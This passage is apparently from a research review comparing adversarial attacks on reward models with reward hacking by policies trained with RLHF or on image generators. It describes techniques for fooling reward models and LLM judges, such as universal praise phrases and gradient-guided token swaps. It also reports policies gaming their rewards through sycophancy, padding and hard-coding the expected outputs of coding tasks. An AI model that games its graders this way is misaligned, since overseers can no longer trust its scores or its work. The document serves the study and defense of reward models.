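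Before training, the permuted responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, well below random tokens. Shuffling the vocabulary did not produce high scores by itself, so the whole rise to 43.78 came from training. However, nine of the attacker's 800 test responses (1.1%) already outscored GPT-5's answers before training. If the training prompts were similar, about six of the 512 responses in the first batch did too. Training therefore had high-scoring gibberish to reinforce from the start, which it would not have with a policy that begins by writing fluent text.

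A language model followed by a fixed shuffle is itself a policy that starts out writing in a scrambled vocabulary. On this reading, Zhang and colleagues kept the training method and changed the starting distribution. Training then exposed severe errors in both reward models, which shows that training a policy's weights on scores can produce unreadable exploits.

The attacker may not have kept writing sensible text in its own vocabulary either. In one response from the permutation setup that the paper prints, a request for a short story is answered with a few programming terms repeated among fragments of several languages. A permutation always replaces a given token with the same other token, so the attacker's original text was presumably repetitive in much the same way. If so, training had led a fluent model away from normal prose once the reward no longer favored it.

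The high scores under the identity mapping also depended on nearly the whole response. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and had the Llama-based model score what remained. The average score was negative for the shortest pieces and stayed below GPT-5's 17.48 for every length up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to more than 30 at 2,048. They take this as a sign that the exploit depends on length. However, cutting a response short also removes its ending, so the last 256 tokens may contain something that the reward model overrates at any length. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

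In either case, a policy that usually writes answers of a few hundred tokens would be unlikely to find this exploit, because it would have to write at least 1,800 tokens of a particular kind of gibberish before the score exceeded that of a good answer. The truncated scores don't show how the attacker found it, though, since its responses may have been close to full length throughout training.

### The missing control

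Neither mapping experiment includes a run without the mapping, so it is unclear how much starting from natural language matters. A control would train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same reward model, with the same prompts, the same response length and no KL penalty, but would score its text as written. If that policy settled on padded or flattering answers with scores around 25, for example, the starting point would be a good explanation of why ordinary exploits are mild. If it drifted into gibberish anyway, the mapping would only have sped up that drift.

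Such a control would also help to measure a second effect of the mapping. The mapping makes gibberish easy to sample, but it also makes ordinary language almost impossible to write, since the attacker would have to find the tokens that the shuffle turns into English. The attacker could not raise its score with a better answer or a longer introduction, as an ordinary policy can, so neither quality ($G$) nor the readable part of the error ($E$) was available to it. The experiment shows that a policy that started in gibberish stayed there while its score rose to more than double GPT-5's, as one would expect if training tends to stay in the region where it begins. It does not show that a policy would choose gibberish when good text was also available.

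Experiments on other reward models provide some of the missing evidence. The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained without any mapping exploited their reward models with natural text, while the gradient search did not, as the sampling explanation predicts. But the two methods also differed in other ways, so their starting points may not fully explain the difference in results.

The translation runs provide more specific evidence, because the hotel reviews that received undeservedly high BLEURT scores resembled text in the translation model's training data. But Yan and colleagues proposed this link only after seeing the exploit. A stronger test would be to remove hotel reviews from that data and see whether the policy finds a different exploit.

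### Whether training prefers nearby solutions

Research on forgetting offers broader evidence. Models often lose old abilities when trained on a new task, and several groups have asked why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Their experiments measure how far training moves a policy, although they do not involve reward models.

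Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, their performance on older tasks hardly changed, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached the same skill but lost much more of their older abilities. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much older abilities declined, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

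Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that could keep a policy close to its start. The policy trains on its own samples, and it learns from failures as well as successes. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that used the policy's own samples moved it much less for the same gain in accuracy, even though one of them ignored failures. A method that learned from failures but used other models' responses behaved like ordinary imitation. Training on its own samples therefore seems to be what keeps the policy close to its start.

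The reason is easiest to see with a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A with 75% and B with 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. This distribution is 0.92 nats from the original. Always answering A would also be correct but is 1.20 nats away, and always answering B is 2.30 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a policy's own samples in this way gives the closest distribution that is always correct. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent. The proof requires a convex family of policies, meaning roughly that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Large neural networks do not generally satisfy this.

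In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty keeps policies close to the starting model. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, again with rewards of 0 or 1. Runs with the penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and without it ($\beta = 0$) showed a similar balance between learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Most of the protection against forgetting must therefore have come from something else, and further tests pointed to training on the policy's own current samples. Training on correct answers collected only once, from the starting model, protected old abilities much less well. This result doesn't quite fit a purely geometric explanation, since filtered samples from the starting model represent the closest correct distribution. Fitting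 a limited set of them for two epochs evidently moves a model further than the theory predicts.

Reinforcement learning does not always preserve old behavior better than imitation, even in simple cases. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a single bell curve that had to move toward a new target. By the time the policy had nearly learned the target, a stand-in for reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behavior, compared with 0.64 for a stand-in for imitation. With two bell curves, one for old behavior and one for new, the imitation stand-in lost 0.12 and the reinforcement learning stand-in lost almost nothing. They argue that real language models resemble the two-curve case.

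Other researchers have found exceptions outside simulations. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of five tasks published in 2025, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found severe forgetting under standard reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier studies used tasks too old or too similar to reveal it. A KL penalty did not prevent the forgetting, because it limits change only on the current task's prompts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher KL divergence predicted more forgetting on one dataset but often went with less forgetting on another, though each correlation used only six runs.

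These objections weaken claims about forgetting more than the sampling explanation. A policy can forget how to read charts while its responses to the current prompts stay close to what it wrote before. Only the current prompts matter for exploits, because the reward model scores the responses to those prompts.

The use of binary rewards is a bigger problem for the comparison. When many answers earn the full reward of 1, training can choose among them, and Shenfeld and colleagues' results are about that choice. A reward model gives almost every response a different score. If one string scores higher than all others, only a policy that always writes it gets the maximum reward, however far that policy is from the starting one. A preference for nearby solutions only breaks ties, so it doesn't protect against a distant response with a higher score. Training still can't move toward such a response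 until the policy samples it or something leading to it.

Even with binary rewards, a policy may not keep the variety of its starting model. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and almost preserves the original proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single output in 88% of cases. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the KL-penalized objective, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its greater distance from the starting model. Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent the ideal distribution will tend to collapse onto a few successful outputs as the penalty weakens. The BLEURT-trained model's two hotel reviews look much like this kind of collapse. An exploit can therefore come from familiar text and still replace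 nearly everything else the policy used to write.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 also depend on conditions that a reward model may not meet. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement-style updates disturb an old behavior by only an exponentially small amount if it overlaps little with the new one. However, the target in that analysis includes the old behavior, whereas a reward model's scores do not require the policy to keep it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a simple linear classifier that produces one token. Imitation makes the classifier copy the style of its examples along with their meaning, which disturbs earlier learning. Exact reinforcement updates from a symmetric start leave style alone because the reward depends only on meaning. Reward models trained on human preferences also reward style, including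 length and a confident tone, so a policy trained on them has an incentive to change its style.

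## Whether gradient access and shared weights explain the difference

Input search and policy training differ in more than their starting points. A search can use the reward model's gradient, while policy training uses only its scores. A search can also fit a separate text to each prompt, while a policy uses the same weights for every prompt.

Gradient access or shared weights might explain why deliberate attacks find stranger text than trained policies do. If gradients are the reason, a search without them should do much worse, and training a policy's weights with them should produce the kind of errors that attacks find. If shared weights are the reason, a search that has to use one text for every prompt should find the exploits that policies find.

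### Text searches with and without gradients

Tamber and colleagues compared three sources of edits in their search: simple changes to characters and words, gradient-guided token swaps, and swaps proposed by a language model. The main target was a reward model without adversarial training. They also attacked two smaller networks that search engines use to score passages for relevance. One was a retriever, which turns the query and the passage into separate vectors, and the other was a reranker, which reads both together. In these attacks, the search edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first.

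| Network attacked | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retriever | 99.7% in 63 steps | 100% in 16 steps | 100% in 34 steps |
| Reranker | 94.2% in 122 steps | 97.9% in 62 steps | 93.8% in 88 steps |
| Reward model | 93.3% in 98 steps | 95.3% in 94 steps | 99.3% in 49 steps |

Gradients made almost no difference in attacks on the reward model. The test covered 300 texts, three rejected responses for each of 100 prompts. Simple edits succeeded on 280 of them and gradient-guided swaps on 286. The average step counts include each failed attack as 512 steps, the maximum. Without the failures, simple edits averaged about 68 steps and gradient-guided swaps about 73, so using the gradient did not reduce the number of steps on the texts where the attack worked.

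This is less surprising because all three versions choose among their candidates by real scores, so the gradient only influences which candidates they try. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes well, but replacing one token with another is a large change, so many swaps the gradient favors may lower the score. A search that checks its candidates against real scores can do about as well with candidates from another source. Gradients did save many steps on the retriever and the reranker, so their value seems to depend on the network.

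Language-model swaps succeeded most often on the reward model, needed about half as many steps, and left the text more readable. One explanation is that most random edits damage a response and lower its score, while fluent substitutes do less damage. If so, the reward model has many errors close to ordinary language that an attacker could find without gradient access.

But some of these successes may not be errors. Tamber and colleagues give an example in which the rejected response explains how to build a generator of racist insults. After 195 language-model swaps, the response advises filtering the output until the tool is almost useless and warns that racist content is illegal, so the higher score was partly justified. The other two attacks on the same response, which took 371 gradient-guided swaps and 4,295 simple edits, produced mostly nonsense. In this case the gradient helped a great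 deal, and the simple edits needed far more than the 512 steps allowed in the main test.

The attacks also had a very large search budget. At 256 candidates per step, an average attack on the reward model used about 12,000 scores per text with language-model swaps and about 24,000 with gradient-guided swaps. When Tamber and colleagues trained policies, they sampled four responses per prompt and went through the prompts once. Judging by their training settings, a whole run used roughly 330,000 scores across about 80,000 prompts, about as many as 26 language-model attacks. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget makes a network look more robust than it is, and an ordinary policy's budget for each prompt is tiny compared with that of these attacks.

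The number of scores per text therefore separates the two methods at least as clearly as the gradient does. Other experiments also don't show a link between gradients and strange text. Zhang and colleagues' attacker found gibberish using only scores, once a token mapping had made it reachable. Many of the tokens that Tiwari and colleagues found by gradient search were ordinary connecting words.

### Image generators trained on gradients or on scores

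The converse case, weight training with access to the gradient, is hard to test on language models. Writing a token is a discrete choice, so the gradient of the score can't pass directly back through the text into the policy's weights. Diffusion models, which generate images, don't have this problem. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. These steps are smooth calculations, so a developer can trace how a small change in any weight would change the finished picture and its score.

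Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator on scores alone. Their method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as an action and uses the gradient estimate

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ denoising steps to go, and $r(x_0, c)$ is the score of the finished picture. As in RLHF, the score is just a number that multiplies the update.

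Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the reward model's gradient instead. By the chain rule, the update in their method, DRaFT, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c) \Big]$$

The last factor is how much each part of the picture affects the score. An attacker who alters images to fool a classifier uses the same information about the classifier. DRaFT therefore uses the information an attacker would use against the reward model, but a policy still generates the images.

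The DRaFT and DDPO groups both started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, both used the same 45 animal names as prompts and the same reward, a network trained to predict how people rate an image's attractiveness. DRaFT raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

More gradient information did not always help. Clark and colleagues got better results by tracing the gradient through only the last denoising step than through all 50, because the gradients grew too large over the longer chain. On HPSv2, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images, the original generator averaged 0.270. Tracing all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, and tracing only the last step raised it to 0.347.

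### What the image generators learned

Black and colleagues trained an image generator for attractiveness, and it began to produce artistic drawings of animals instead of natural-looking ones. The images that people had rated highest were mostly artwork, so this exploit exaggerates a real preference. When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the generator eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. Measuring file size involves no neural network whose errors could be exploited, so that failure is a case of Goodhart's law.

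Another of their runs produced something much closer to an adversarial input. LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, described each picture, and the reward measured how well its description matched the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to draw text resembling the number instead of the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under a garbled version of the words "six turtles". Black and colleagues identify this as a typographic attack, a known way to fool such models by putting words in a picture.

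The number of turtles in an image is easy to check, and no rater preference would explain the high score. The run had no access to LLaVA's gradient, so training on scores alone can find an error already known from work on adversarial inputs. The failure was milder in a test with four prompts, where Black and colleagues trained on one reward model and checked the results with another. For one prompt, the second model's scores began to fall within 25,000 scored images, a decline they describe as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

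Gradient training failed in similar ways. Clark and colleagues saw images improve before collapsing into near copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the reward network's units did not prevent the collapse. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colorful but less like photographs, and a generator trained on several rewards sometimes added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When Clark and colleagues overtrained a generator to make images that are hard to compress, it produced harsh, fine-grained texture and lost much of the meaning, and one picture shows an octopus with more than eight arms.

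These results look like exaggerated taste, repetition and visible damage, which also occur when policies train on scores alone. Although DRaFT had the gradient needed to find nearly invisible changes like those Szegedy and colleagues found, the results do not resemble such changes.

Clark and colleagues ran a more direct test by deliberately attacking an image classifier, ResNet-50. They rewarded a generator when the classifier put its picture in the wrong class, for example by labeling a mouse as a cat. The generator gave its animals cat-like textures but left their shapes mostly unchanged. The result is adversarial because the shape still shows a mouse, but people can see and name the pattern that fools the classifier. The generator did not produce meaningless noise, even with gradient access and an adversarial reward.

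Two features of the experiment may have made meaningless patterns less likely. Clark and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which limited how much the generator could change. They also did not require the picture to stay close to an original, so the generator's changes did not have to be invisible.

A check with a second reward model also suggests that gradient training does more than exploit errors specific to one network. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore, another model of human preferences, and the generator's HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. However, the two reward models started from the same image-and-text network, so the gain may partly reflect errors they share.

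### Recent comparisons of the two methods

Newer work describes failures with both kinds of training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines generators trained by reinforcement learning on several types of reward, including human preference models and measures of how well an image matches its prompt. In every setting, the generators produced unrealistic artifacts that scored highly. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that optimizing PickScore tended to reduce image quality, while optimizing a reward for correctly drawn text made images slightly less attractive.

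*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) lists the gradient-based method of Clark and colleagues among those that suffer from reward hacking, and adds that early stopping ends training before the collapse but doesn't remove its cause. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), states that gradient methods are faster and often achieve better final performance.

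This speed makes it hard to compare failures fairly. After the same number of updates, a gradient-trained generator has usually optimized its reward much further, and its images may look worse for that reason alone. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) removed one other difference by running DDPO and AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT, on the same version of Stable Diffusion. To isolate the effect of the gradient, researchers would also have to compare images with equal scores and have people judge what is wrong with them. Most evidence about the failures comes from separate studies of each method, which can show that both methods fail in similar ways but not how often each failure occurs at a given score.

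### One phrase for every text

Because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, training favors habits that work on many prompts. The universal translations are an extreme case. If this pressure makes exploits milder, it should also make the exploits found by an adversarial search milder when they have to work on many prompts.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ran a search of this kind against language models prompted to act as judges. For a text $x$ and an added phrase $\delta$, an ordinary search would maximize the judge's score $s(x + \delta)$ separately for each text. They looked for a single phrase that maximizes the average:

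$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, s(x + \delta) \,\big]$$

Their method needs only the scores from the judge, FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that rated texts from 1 to 5. It appends each word in an English word list to a small set of texts, keeps the word that raises the average score most, and then repeats the process for the next word. They used 40 news summaries or 24 dialogue responses to find each phrase, and tested it on passages and dialogues that the search had not used.

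| Quality that the judge rated | Average score without the phrase | Average score with four added words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 |

With four added words, FlanT5-xl ranked nearly every text first among the candidates for its passage or dialogue. Some phrases also worked on larger judges, including GPT-3.5, although the results were mixed for summaries and weaker when the more powerful models rated overall quality. Even without the added words, FlanT5-xl's overall ratings correlated poorly with human ratings (0.25 for summaries and 0.36 for dialogue), so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

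The phrases worked much less well when the judge compared two texts instead of rating one. They raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to attack because the judge assesses the phrase relative to another text, and the phrase has to work whatever that text is. The reward model in RLHF is usually easier to exploit in this respect, because it scores each response alone.

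In some ways, these phrases resemble what policies find. Many of the words chosen to raise absolute ratings are praise, which fits almost any text. The closest example from policy training comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which a policy learned to write a stock phrase announcing a solution. Both exploits are short and legible, work on many inputs and partly transfer to other judges. But the phrases found by search aren't fluent writing. People don't normally end a summary with a list of compliments, whereas a language model often writes the stock phrase anyway.

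Even this resemblance is hard to interpret, because the word list contained only English words and the search could not have found a string of word fragments or punctuation. That explains why the phrases are legible, but not why so many of the chosen words are praise. Raina and colleagues also tried a gradient-guided search for a universal phrase. It was less effective than the greedy search, as one would expect if gradients matter little for this kind of attack.

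Their attempt at detection also doesn't show that the phrases read naturally. They flagged texts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On test sets in which half the texts contained a phrase, the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text. But perplexity is an average over the whole text, so four odd words at the end of a long summary barely affect it.

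Tiwari and colleagues' search also had to find one sequence for several texts, but it could use any token in the vocabulary. It still produced mostly connecting words, which fits the idea that text that has to work everywhere will draw on common language, even if the result is not natural writing.

To test properly whether exploits are mild because they have to work on every prompt, researchers would run the same search twice on the same reward model with the full vocabulary, first for each text separately and then for all texts together. They would then ask people which results are legible and which contain something a rater might like. If the separate searches produced gibberish and the shared search produced praise or padding, the explanation would be a good one. Raina and colleagues' experiment covers only the shared search with a restricted vocabulary.

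Shared weights can explain at most part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker policy that used one set of weights for every prompt, and it still learned to produce gibberish. Training on many prompts may favor exploits that work across all of them, but those exploits can also be gibberish.

Universal exploits may also be hard to find without optimization. When Tamber and colleagues inserted random, unrelated sentences into good responses, the untreated reward model gave the altered response a higher score in only 2.3% of cases. Arbitrary additions usually lower the score, so a policy has to find the uncommon ones that raise it on most prompts.

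### How shared weights can spread an exploit

Shared weights can also help a policy reach outputs that it would never find by training on one prompt. Black and colleagues trained their generator on prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model never drew successfully. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because no sample would have earned a useful reward, but the generator improved on it by learning from other prompts in the same run. An exploit could spread in the same way, from an easy prompt where the policy finds it to prompts where the policy would hardly ever have sampled it.

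A shared habit can produce different outputs for different prompts. The generator that wrote numbers into its pictures used one trick for many prompts but changed the number to match each prompt. The policy that wrote over-optimized Reddit summaries similarly filled a fixed template with details from each post. A search for one fixed phrase can't find exploits of this kind, so it sets a stricter requirement than policy training does. A search for one editing rule, with the exact edit depending on the prompt, would imitate policy training better.

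Clark and colleagues' comparison of DRaFT with DOODL suggests another way to isolate the effect of shared weights. DOODL also uses the reward's gradient, but it leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise separately for each image, using 20 updates in their tests. Both methods use the same generator and reward, but DRaFT has to find weights that work for all prompts. If DOODL's images contained more network-specific errors than DRaFT's at the same score, shared weights would be a likely cause. If people saw the same exaggerated colors and details in both, the generator's own habits would be a better explanation.

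## Whether both kinds of exploit come from the same flaws in the reward model

Deliberate attacks and ordinary training usually produce different text, but they could exploit the same flaws. For example, a reward model that responds to surface features more than meaning might overrate both a padded answer and a scrambled one. In that case, fixing the flaw to block attacks would also keep ordinary policies from exploiting it.

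The two views predict different results. If policy exploits are adversarial inputs, then hardening a reward model (training it on attacks until they stop working) should delay overoptimization. An exploit found on one reward model should tend to fail on others, because the error is specific to one network. If the exploits follow human taste, hardening should help little, and reward models trained on similar ratings should have the same exploits.

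Neither prediction is strict. An exploit can transfer without reflecting taste, as the altered digits of Szegedy and colleagues did. A reward model can also exaggerate a real preference, as Singhal and colleagues found with length, and hardening might remove the exaggeration. The error of reward model $i$ therefore needs three parts:

$$R_i - G = (H - G) + S + \varepsilon_i$$

$H - G$ is the raters' error. $S$ is error that reward models share for other reasons, such as common training data or a common pretrained network, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error specific to model $i$. Hardening can reduce $S$ and $\varepsilon_i$, but leaves the raters' error in place unless the added examples contradict the raters. Comparing reward models reveals only $\varepsilon_i$.

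### Training on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues turned their attacks into training data without collecting new labels. In each added pair, the rejected response came from the adversarial policy and the preferred response came from the starting model. The reward model had scored the adversarial response higher, so every pair corrected a mistake. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

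They then trained ordinary policies on the hardened reward models. With 8-billion-parameter reward models fitted to a public set of human preferences, the policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with standard reward models. In the simulated setup, where a larger reward model supplied the labels, hardening raised the best gold reward only slightly and mainly prevented its later decline. The policies' responses also grew much less in length than usual.

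This supports the attacker view, since about 1,000 examples of text that ordinary policies hardly ever write made ordinary training more stable. But the result is harder to interpret because of RRM, a comparison method that adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. In the simulated setup, the standard reward model already ranked all such pairs correctly. RRM was still a strong competitor, although training on attacks gave more stable runs. Part of the benefit of training on attacks may therefore come from showing the reward model more kinds of bad text, whether or not it had scored that text wrongly. A good control would add 1,000 of the adversarial policy's failed attacks to the training data.

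Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacks are not very diverse. Hardening tripled the compute required but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which was 84.0% on a standard benchmark with hardening and 83.3% without it. In the runs with human preference data, two language models and another reward model judged the policies. One of these judges, Llama 405B, had missed most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, so the judges may also have missed some of the later decline.

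### Training against edited text

Tamber and colleagues hardened their reward models by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; R(x, \tilde{y}) - R(x, y)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is an altered copy of response $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the altered copy scores higher than the original. The researchers altered responses with simple edits, gradient-guided token swaps or an inserted, unrelated sentence. A fourth method, PGD, shifts the vectors that represent tokens inside the network in the direction that most increases the training loss. Their combined method uses all four. They also tried training the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores.

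The table gives the success rates of attacks on the 3-billion-parameter reward model after each kind of training.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Shifted token vectors (PGD) | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
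| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps protected against simple edits almost as well as training on the simple edits themselves. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and helped a little against edits, but training on edits barely reduced the success of inserted sentences. These results suggest several partly overlapping flaws rather than a single one. Language-model swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined method, although the average attack needed 83 steps instead of 49.

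The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies using standard and hardened reward models and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their responses to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with the most strongly hardened reward model won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5%. With the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the first result is a 52% win rate, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.09.

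Policies trained on hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model. This alone is weak evidence of fewer exploits, because a policy under a KL penalty drifts less when drifting gains it less reward, and hardening might also have reduced the reward for real improvements. Less drift together with better answers is more convincing. The strongly hardened reward model predicted ordinary preferences worse than the standard one, as measured by loss on held-out pairs, yet it produced a better policy. The gain therefore probably came from robustness rather than greater accuracy on normal text.

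However, the policies improved even though hardening had not fixed most of the flaws that language-model swaps exploit. This also suggests that policies rarely find those flaws in ordinary training runs of this length.

Researchers could test the two views more directly by continuing to train a policy against a hardened reward model until the gold reward fell, then reading the responses. If only padding and flattery remained, hardening would have removed the network's errors but left the raters' preferences. If new kinds of broken text appeared, the policy would be exploiting other errors in the network.

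### Whether exploits work on other reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also tested their attacks on reward models other than the original target. They found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This fits their finding that the adversarial policy exploited a different flaw in each target, but the method partly guarantees such a result because it rewards the policy for getting a low score from a second reward model. In the attack on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy was trained to find attacks that didn't transfer to it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used an in-house model instead, so its failure to transfer to the 340-billion-parameter model is better evidence of a flaw specific to one network.

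In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that a policy trained in the ordinary way can gain reward on one model without gaining any on another trained on the same data, even though the policy has no incentive to score badly on the second. They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many reward models fit the preference data but disagree about other text. If the policy had only exaggerated traits that raters like, both scores should have risen. So ordinary policies also exploit errors specific to one reward model, as the attacker view predicts.

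### What ensembles remove

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. In an invented example, one exploit gains 6 points from one of three models and nothing from the others, while a padded answer gains 1 point from all three. Averaging the scores reduces the first gain to 2 points, and taking the lowest score reduces it to zero. The padded answer still gains 1 point under either method. An ensemble can therefore reduce or remove the gain from an error that only one model makes, but not from one that all the models share.

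In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used best-of-N sampling, with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and also trained policies. Their main plots use reward models with 44 million parameters. With best-of-N sampling, they saw no overoptimization under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, and they reported that these two methods improved performance by up to 70%. The plain average still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In policy training, the same two methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

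In this experiment, a larger reward model both supplied the labels and served as the gold judge, so the simulated rater's preferences were the gold standard and $H - G$ was zero by definition. The wrong labels added noise, but no consistent human taste for the policy to exploit. Policies still overoptimized, so overoptimization doesn't require human taste.

Full ensembles take a lot of compute because each member is a separate network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three final layers that each produced a score. This reduced overoptimization compared with a single score, even though the three scores were computed with nearly all the same weights. Some exploitable errors may therefore arise in the last layer, where the network turns its internal state into a score.

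Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble used the same preference data, so differences in human taste can't explain why separate pretraining helped. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network must therefore share some errors that don't come from the raters.

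These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far smaller than current ones. A newer study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeatedly retrained the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's responses, again with a gold reward model in place of human labelers. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when the researchers kept the data from all earlier rounds. This supports the critics who argue that regular feedback corrects errors as policies find them. But most methods gained little after three rounds. Whatever the design, a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds, and it can't have come from human taste because no humans rated the responses.

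### Hardening and ensembles against mild exploits

In 2026, Beigi and colleagues compared these defenses on exploits that the milder view emphasizes. They trained policies in three settings and measured how often the policies abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed, how long their responses became, and how often they gamed coding tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into a program. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

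| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length, in tokens | Code gaming rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
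| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Compared with standard reinforcement learning, hardening removed 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 72% of the rise in length, far more than expected if these traits came only from human taste. But the right baseline is uncertain. Adversarial Reward Auditing used a KL penalty, and if the hardened runs did too, hardening itself lowered sycophancy by only about 6 percentage points, from 53.8% to 47.6%. By the same comparison, the ensemble lowered it by only 4 points. Length still fell considerably, from 261 to 198 tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models exaggerate a weak preference for longer answers.

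Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining sycophancy and gaming to biases that Bukharin and colleagues' method misses because both of its reward models learned them from their data.

### A detector inside the reward model

Adversarial Reward Auditing works in two stages. In the first, a policy called the hacker trains against a frozen reward model while a second network, the auditor, learns to detect its exploits. The auditor receives the reward model's internal state just before the final layer and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The hacker's reward is

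$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

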